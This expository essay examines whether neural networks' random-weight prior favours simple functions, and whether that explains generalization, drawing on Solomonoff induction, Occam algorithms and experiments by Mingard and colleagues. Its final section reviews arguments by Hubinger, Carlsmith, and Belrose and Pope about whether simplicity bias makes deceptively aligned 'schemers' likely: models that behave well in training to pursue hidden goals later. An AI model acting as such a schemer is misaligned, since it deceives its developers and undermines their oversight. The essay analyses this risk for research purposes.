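When the inputs are listed in ascending order, parity is by far the most complex of these functions. In a Gray code, each step changes one bit, so parity becomes 0101...01 and is simpler than copying the last bit. Another flaw is that LZ complexity differs between the copying functions, by 7 bits in one order and 14 in the other, even though a fully connected network must produce them all with the same probability if its first-layer weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. Such a network treats all seven input bits alike.

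Mingard and colleagues answer the general objection by noting that a complicated order needs its own description, which should count towards the complexity. This is a good reply when the inputs are shuffled arbitrarily, since specifying an arbitrary order of 128 inputs takes about 716 bits. It is less convincing for a Gray code, because a short rule generates it.

Their stronger defence is the agreement with formula length and sensitivity, which don't depend on the order. But both measures also rate parity as complex, although a short program computes it. These measures seem to describe the network's bias better than K does, which weakens the case that the network is biased towards short programs as such. Mingard and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, nobody has compared the measures in this way on image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR10.

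### Is simplicity what makes the prior universal?

Even for Solomonoff's own prior, it is unclear whether the preference for simplicity contributes to the guarantees. Sterkenburg points out that the guarantees follow from dominance alone, and that one can construct the same set of universal priors without giving shorter programs more weight.

Suppose the coin that supplies the program lands on 1 in 90% of tosses. A program of twenty 1s then has a probability of about 12%, while a program of five 0s has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so longer programs can be much more probable than shorter ones. Yet the universal machines, apart from some with unsuitable encodings, produce the same set of priors with this coin as with a fair one. A third construction replaces random programs with an average over all the distributions that a program can approximate from below, using any positive weights that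 a program can calculate. The link between simplicity and good prediction therefore depends on which of several equivalent descriptions one chooses.

Every computable predictor favours simple outputs in some description language. For example, a Shannon-Fano-Elias code gives short descriptions to the probable outputs of any distribution, even patternless ones. So saying that a prior favours simple functions is informative only if one defines simplicity independently of the prior, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did by using LZ.

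Calling a network an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor runs into a similar problem, because the label doesn't distinguish a good learner from a bad one. A common way to approximate his prior is to limit how many steps programs may run. Sterkenburg argues that any computable method counts as such an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit. The machine only needs to reach that method before any others.

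The argument that the choice of language stops mattering once there are enough data relies on the full uncomputable prior. Neth (2023) presents the problem as a dilemma. Supporters of a universal prior can use an approximation to avoid uncomputability or appeal to convergence to avoid the dependence on language, but they can't do both, because two computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions.

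Sterkenburg accepts that the match between a network's prior, a popular compression algorithm and real data is interesting and possibly significant. He objects to treating LZ as a stand-in for the one correct measure of simplicity. He recommends asking which kinds of data this bias is appropriate for, a question that can't be answered with Solomonoff's theory. His advice seems right for the Boolean networks, where the predictions are calculated from the measured prior, not the universal prior.

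### The dispute over Occam algorithms

There is another attempt to justify a preference for simplicity, and it doesn't need an uncomputable prior. In 1987, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved a theorem about what they called Occam algorithms. Suppose an unknown function has a description of ℓ bits and labels m examples. An Occam algorithm must find a hypothesis that fits all of them and has a description of at most

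ℓ^c × m^α bits,

where c is at least 1 and α is at least 0 but below 1. The allowance may grow with the data, but more slowly than the data do. There are about 2 to this power hypotheses within the allowance, so the classical bound for a finite list applies. With ℓ = 20, c = 1 and α = 0.5, the algorithm may use 2,000 bits for 10,000 examples, and its error is at most 14% with 99% confidence. For a million examples it may use 20,000 bits, and the limit drops to 1.4%.

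Herrmann argues in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* that this theorem doesn't show that simplicity leads to truth. The proof depends only on the number of hypotheses, so an equally long list of complex ones would give the same guarantee. He describes an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that searches only the most complex hypotheses in a class. It needs the same number of examples, as long as one of its hypotheses fits the data. Herrmann thinks Occam algorithms also need this kind of assumption, because nobody knows in advance whether the true function is among the simple hypotheses. He adds that the length of a hypothesis depends on the language used to express it.

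Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend the algorithms but not the philosophical conclusion. Louis also co-wrote the papers on networks by Valle Pérez, Mingard and their colleagues. Keinath-Esmail and Louis object that a class with infinitely many descriptions has no most complex member, so the Anti-Occam algorithm isn't well defined. An Occam algorithm also always allows at least ℓ bits, so its list always includes the true function. A learner can start with the shortest hypotheses and allow longer ones until something fits. A learner who restricts the list in another way needs to know something about the target to be sure of including it.

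The two sides agree on the main point, as Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that the number of hypotheses matters, not their individual complexity, and that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* supports this with a case in which most of the allowed rules are very long programs and a bound of the same type still holds. Preferring simple hypotheses still has a practical advantage, because complexity has a natural minimum and provides a convenient order in which to search. In *Minds and Machines*, Sterkenburg draws on arguments from both sides to give a qualified justification of Occam's razor.

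A prior proportional to 2^(−K) has the same practical advantage without a search. Under the bound for weighted lists of functions, a target of K bits adds about K × ln 2 to the numerator, so the learner needs few examples for a simple target and doesn't have to know K beforehand. This is a good reason to want such a prior when one knows little about the target, but it doesn't explain why random networks should have one, or why real targets should have a low K in the prior's description language.

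### Small weights and short programs

Some researchers have tried to connect networks and Kolmogorov complexity more directly. In 1997, Schmidhuber searched for networks whose weights a short program can generate. Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argue that real-world data tends to have low complexity and that machine-learning models are biased towards low complexity, which would explain why the same kind of model works on many tasks. Their argument is about how well models match data, so it doesn't require a network's prior to dominate every other prior.

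Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a trained network as a compressor. The total description length is the number of bits needed to describe a model, plus the number needed to correct its predictions on the training data. Suppose one model takes 100 bits to describe and 0.2 bits per example to correct, while another takes 500 bits and 0.05 bits per example. The first has the shorter total up to about 2,700 examples, and the second has the shorter total beyond that. In tests with coloured handwritten digits, networks moved between simple and complex features as this theory predicted. However, Marty and colleagues note that the description length of a model depends on the learner, which may have prior knowledge built in. Their results therefore support compression as measured by the network's own description lengths, and don't involve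 a universal language.

Musat's theorem gives the most precise connection to K so far. As K(f) grows, the ratio of the smallest weight norm with which a transformer can compute f to K(f) / log2 K(f) approaches 1. The theorem covers transformers that run the same layer in a loop and add one position to their memory at each step, which lets them imitate any Turing machine. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and no larger than a fixed maximum. The norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to a power p of at least 1, divided by δ^p. If all non-zero weights have size δ, the norm is the number of non-zero weights, so a function with a complexity of one million bits needs roughly 50,000 of them.

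The proof works in both directions:

- *From network to program.* A program can list the positions and values of the network's N non-zero weights and then simulate it. Each position takes about log2(N) bits and each value only a few, so the program has about N × log2(N) bits. A network with a small norm therefore computes a function with a short program.
- *From program to network.* A sparse matrix can store a program of n bits in the positions of its non-zero entries. Each entry carries about log2(n) bits, so about n / log2(n) entries are enough. A comparatively small circuit reads the program, and the rest of the network runs it.

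The theorem is relevant to practice because training often includes a penalty on large weights. Musat proves that the best possible solution under such a penalty compresses the data about as well as the single most probable function under a prior proportional to 2^(−K). This holds only in the limit of infinitely complex tasks, and only if the strength of the penalty matches the complexity of the task. The theorem doesn't address whether training finds the best solution. The constant that separates one programming language from another also disappears in the limit, so the theorem can't be used to predict which of two moderately simple functions a real network will favour.

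Musat's result for the single best network doesn't carry over easily to a prior. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, but their minimum norm grows only as K / log2 K. If each function's weight in the prior fell exponentially with its norm, the weights would sum to infinity, because the number of functions grows faster than the weights fall. Drawing the network parameters independently at random doesn't easily give a suitable prior either, since large looped networks drawn this way almost never both have a small norm and produce any output.

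### A universal prior by design

One can also build in universality deliberately. Musat describes work by Shaw and colleagues (2026), who rely on the ability of some transformers to run any program. They choose a prior that gives each set of weights a probability based on the algorithmic complexity of the function it computes. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) instead train networks to predict data generated by random programs on a universal machine. Because these data come from a version of Solomonoff's prior, such a network can learn to imitate his predictor within the limits of its size and the programs' running time.

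Neither method shows that ordinary random weights have this property. Shaw and colleagues' prior comes from the distribution they chose, and Grau-Moya and colleagues' comes from the training data. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew weights from standard distributions that contain no information about programs, so any preference for simple functions had to come from the architecture. That makes their finding more surprising, but the preference they found is narrower than Solomonoff's because it leaves out some functions that a short loop can compute.

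## Is the claim trivial, or too weak to explain generalization?

Someone can accept every measurement of the prior and still doubt that it explains anything. The simplicity bias bound could be true but uninformative, because the coding argument applies to any map with a short description, even a uniform one, and researchers can adjust the bound's constants a and b to fit their data.

### Could the prediction have failed?

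In *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (2023), Carlsmith wrote that the theorem behind the bound seemed "fairly vacuous" from a summary he had read. For any known distribution over parameters, we can assign the shortest codes to the most probable functions, which gives those functions short descriptions whatever they look like.

Carlsmith warns against "trivial simplicity", in which "simple" is just another word for "probable". Suppose each of a thousand people in a town is equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" then counts as simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but only because more people fit the description. Occam's razor is a real claim only if we define simplicity without reference to probability.

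The objection is correct for the version of the bound that uses K(x|g,n), which takes the map as given when describing an output. The version that uses K(x) doesn't take the map as given, so it can fail when the map is complicated. It failed for the random 32 × 32 matrix, whose probable outputs were no simpler than its improbable ones.

Adjustable constants are a more serious problem. Any finite set of points lies below some sloping line, so drawing one above the data proves little. But Dingle and colleagues calculated the slope instead of fitting it, so adjusting b could only move the line up or down.

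Whether the common functions are simple doesn't depend on the choice of constants. At most about one 128-bit string in 10^19 has a program of 64 bits or fewer. If probability were unrelated to complexity, the Boolean network's most common functions would therefore almost certainly have been patternless, but they had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. A single patternless function with a probability of 1% would have been a clear counterexample. Carlsmith finds these experiments "more substantive and interesting" than the theorem.

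The objection therefore applies to the coding argument, which doesn't predict how strongly a given network will be biased, but not to the measurements.

### Probable functions and typical draws

Even a strong simplicity bias doesn't mean that a random network will probably compute a simple function. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we toss it 128 times. The most probable sequence is 128 heads, with a probability of about 4 × 10^(−29). Any particular sequence of 77 heads and 51 tails is about a billion times less probable. Yet we will get between 66 and 88 heads about 96% of the time, because so many sequences fall in that range. A typical result takes about 124 bits to describe, almost as many as the 128 needed for a fair coin.

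The chaotic tanh networks of Mingard and colleagues are similar, since they strongly favour simple functions but nearly always compute complex ones.

For generalization, what matters is which functions remain probable after the network has fit the training data. A rough calculation for the seven-bit system shows how this depends on the strength of the bias. Suppose that there are 2^K functions of complexity K, that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), and that the target has a complexity of 20. A function unrelated to the target fits m training examples with probability 2^(−m). The target therefore has a weight of 2^(−20α), while all unrelated functions together have a weight of about

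2^(−m) × Σ 2^((1−α)K),

where the sum runs over K from 0 to 128. The table shows when the target starts to outweigh them.

| α | Half of random networks lie above K = | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 118 | 35 |
| 0.65 | 125 | 60 |
| 0 (no bias) | 127 | all 128 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.9 makes a typical random network almost as complex as possible, but the target still outweighs the unrelated functions after only eight more examples. The complexity of a typical draw is therefore a poor guide to how much data a learner needs. These example counts are minimums, because functions that agree with the target on most inputs are harder to rule out, especially when the bias is weak. The calculation suggests that, at least for simple targets, learning gets harder more gradually than Mingard and colleagues expect. They expect even an α slightly below 1 to make it much harder.

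Learning a simple target function requires only that it have a high enough prior probability. The simplicity bias bound can't guarantee this, because it is only an upper limit on that probability.

### Does volume explain anything?

Random networks that fit the training data usually do well on new data too. Saying that good solutions fill most of the volume restates this without explaining it, because a solution's volume is the probability of drawing it at random.

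Whether a solution is good also depends on the target function. In the example of the threshold unit with 27 settings, 86% of the volume that fits the two training examples generalizes perfectly if the target is constant 0, but only 7% does if the target is "x1 and not x2". The network, the training set and all the volumes are the same in both cases.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* concludes that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a fundamental explanation. It regards simplicity bias as the better starting point, because the architecture and the distribution of its parameters determine P(f) without reference to test data. If the target is simple and the prior favours simple functions, guess-and-check is likely to find the target after relatively few draws. The large volume of good solutions is then a consequence of the bias.

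The volume hypothesis still has some content, because it is an alternative to the view that the optimizer is responsible for generalization. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for fitting the training data while doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks fit the training set almost perfectly but had a test accuracy below 53% on a two-class task, compared with 98.5% for ordinary SGD. Bad solutions therefore exist, and they were often close to the good ones in parameter space, so distance doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids them. It could avoid them because they take up little volume or because the gradient leads elsewhere, and comparing SGD with random sampling can help decide between these explanations.

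Explaining generalization by simplicity instead of volume removes the circularity only if we measure simplicity independently of volume. We need to choose a complexity measure in advance, then show that the prior favours functions with low complexity and that the target is one of them. Mingard and colleagues could do all of this for Boolean functions because they chose the targets themselves.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* provides only indirect evidence of simplicity bias. For every network and dataset in the study, the distribution of test accuracy among parameter settings that fit the training data became more sharply peaked as the number of training examples increased. The paper interprets this as probability concentrating on a smaller set of functions, consistent with simplicity bias. But the study didn't measure the functions' complexity, and more data would also narrow the range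 of plausible functions under many priors that don't favour simple ones.

### Are real targets simple?

A prior that favours simple functions explains success only on tasks whose targets are simple in the same sense. For some tasks we can check this without training a network. Belrose and Pope discuss a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would get about one in 20,000 new sums right, but networks generalize on this task.

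Addition has a short program, so we know the target is simple without having to infer it from the network's success. But a short program isn't enough to show that a target suits the prior, since parity also has a short program and doesn't suit it.

Nobody has a similarly short program for recognizing cats. A trained network is a program that labels photographs, but it is too long to show that the labels are simple. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 has about 1.65 million parameters, or 53 million bits at 32 bits each, while listing the labels of the 50,000 training images takes only about 166,000 bits. The network might have a much shorter description, but we can't tell that from its size.

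We could instead use the marginal likelihood P(S) to measure how far the labels can be compressed, since they can be encoded in about log2(1/P(S)) bits. The 2018 estimates imply that 10,000 MNIST labels can be compressed to about 2,000 bits under a convolutional network's prior, but that the CIFAR10 labels can't be compressed at all under a fully connected network's prior. Even the MNIST result depends on a network, because the code comes from the network's prior.

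Mingard and colleagues offer little direct evidence about real data. They write that MNIST and CIFAR10 are "thought to be relatively simple" and cite other work for this. But even if the images are simple, the labelling may not be. They also argue in the other direction, that the success of networks on many scientific problems suggests something deep about the structure of nature. This inference is reasonable if we already accept that networks succeed because of their simplicity bias, but it can't also serve as evidence for that explanation.

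The evidence in Hubinger (2022), *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, has a similar weakness. Hubinger argues that real-world data follow a simplicity prior rather than a speed prior, which would favour functions that take little computation. He cites an experiment with language models of different sizes on a translation task. Among the models that fit the training data well, the smallest did worst on test data. He treats the smallest model as the one that uses the least computation, and concludes that a speed prior doesn't suit real data.

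But a small model also has fewer parameters to describe, and Carlsmith suggests the number of parameters an algorithm uses as one measure of its simplicity. By that measure, the experiment could count against a preference for simplicity. The experiment also measures how well networks perform, so it doesn't provide independent evidence about the data.

The best reply to this objection is that the explanation is conditional. It predicts that a stronger simplicity bias will help on simple targets and matter less on complex ones, as it did in the experiments with Boolean functions and partly randomized MNIST labels. Those results don't show why the labels people give to photographs should be simple, a premise that Sterkenburg and colleagues question.

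A more independent test would measure the complexity of real labels without using a neural network, then check whether that complexity predicts how well networks learn them. The measure would have to take the images into account, because a list of class labels in random order looks patternless even if a simple rule connects each image to its label.

### What the prior leaves out

P(f) is fixed before training, but much of what practitioners care about happens during training or depends on choosing between good designs. Mingard and colleagues therefore separate two questions and use the prior to answer only the first. The "first-order" question is why models that can fit almost anything generalize at all. It goes back at least to the statistician Leo Breiman, who asked in 1995 why networks with far too many parameters don't overfit. The "second-order" question is how to improve a model that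 already generalizes reasonably well, for example by changing its architecture, tuning its training or adding altered copies of the data.

A good reason for this separation is that the first-order puzzle isn't unique to trained neural networks. Gaussian processes and kernel methods can also fit random labels, yet they reach low error on standard image datasets. They also show double descent: as capacity grows, test error falls, rises, and then falls again once the model has more than enough capacity to fit the training data. These models don't learn features, so a high-capacity model can generalize without feature learning.

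But feature learning may be necessary for the best results. When researchers sample an infinitely wide random network that fits the training data, the data affect the distribution of the last layer's weights but not the earlier layers'. SGD can train the earlier layers to detect useful patterns, such as wheels in photographs of cars. Mingard and colleagues expect feature learning to be an important reason that deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets, but say researchers are only beginning to understand it.

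A prior over functions also leaves out how a network computes its function. Two networks might label every image in a dataset identically, even though only one has a wheel detector. They count as the same function, but the one with the detector might learn to recognize lorries from far fewer examples. To account for this, a theory needs to describe the network's internal features or how its function changes with further training.

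The theory partly covers differences between architectures, since each architecture has its own prior. But a prior can match the data better without favoring simple functions more strongly. A convolutional network, for example, can do better because it applies the same local filters across an image.

The boundary between the two questions is also less clear than it sounds. With 10,000 training images, the fully connected network in the 2018 experiments had an error of 34% on two-class CIFAR10, compared with 50% for guessing. A well-tuned ResNet trained on the full dataset has an error of about 6% on the harder ten-class version. Some of this improvement comes from having five times as many images, but the second-order part may still be larger than the part the prior is meant to explain.

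Large language models are further from the theory's assumptions. Training in the experiments usually stops when a network first labels every training example correctly. A model that predicts the next word of a text can't reach that point, because the same words can be followed by different ones. The Bayesian approach can handle this uncertainty by weighting functions by how well they predict the data, but the experiments didn't test that version.

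Developers also usually train language models further after pretraining. This later training starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones, so the relevant prior is the distribution of functions near the pretrained model, which may be very different from P(f). Mingard and colleagues think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds, although the initial simplicity bias may also contribute.

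### Arguments about deceptive AI

Some writers on AI safety use the prior to argue about whether trained systems will have hidden goals. A deceptively aligned system, or schemer, behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue a different goal later. Hubinger cites the work of Mingard and colleagues as evidence that the result of training depends little on the path it takes. If training favours the simplest model that performs well, he expects that model to be deceptive, because an aligned model has to specify the goal its developers intended, which may be complicated, while a deceptive one can have any simple long-term goal. Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals but thinks the difference may be very small, because a capable model already needs to understand the relevant concepts and only has to mark one as its goal. Choosing one of 2^50 concepts takes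 about 50 bits, which at one parameter per bit is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith also notes that favouring simple functions may work because patterns in the world are simple, but that this doesn't apply to goals, since there is no "true" goal for the model to discover.

Belrose and Pope reply that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can succeed. Sensitivity to inputs is closer to what researchers have measured in random networks than the length of a goal is, but the argument isn't decisive, because a function that behaves differently on only a few inputs can still have low average sensitivity. The prior also gives probabilities to input-output functions, not to goals, so if two systems respond identically to every possible input,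 P(f) can't show whether either has a hidden goal. If an honest system and a deceptive one would behave differently on some inputs outside the training set, the prior could favour one of them. To find out which, researchers would have to compare the probabilities of two functions that are far too large for sampling to give an estimate. Knowing which goal is shorter to describe wouldn't settle it, since a short description doesn't guarantee a high prior probability.
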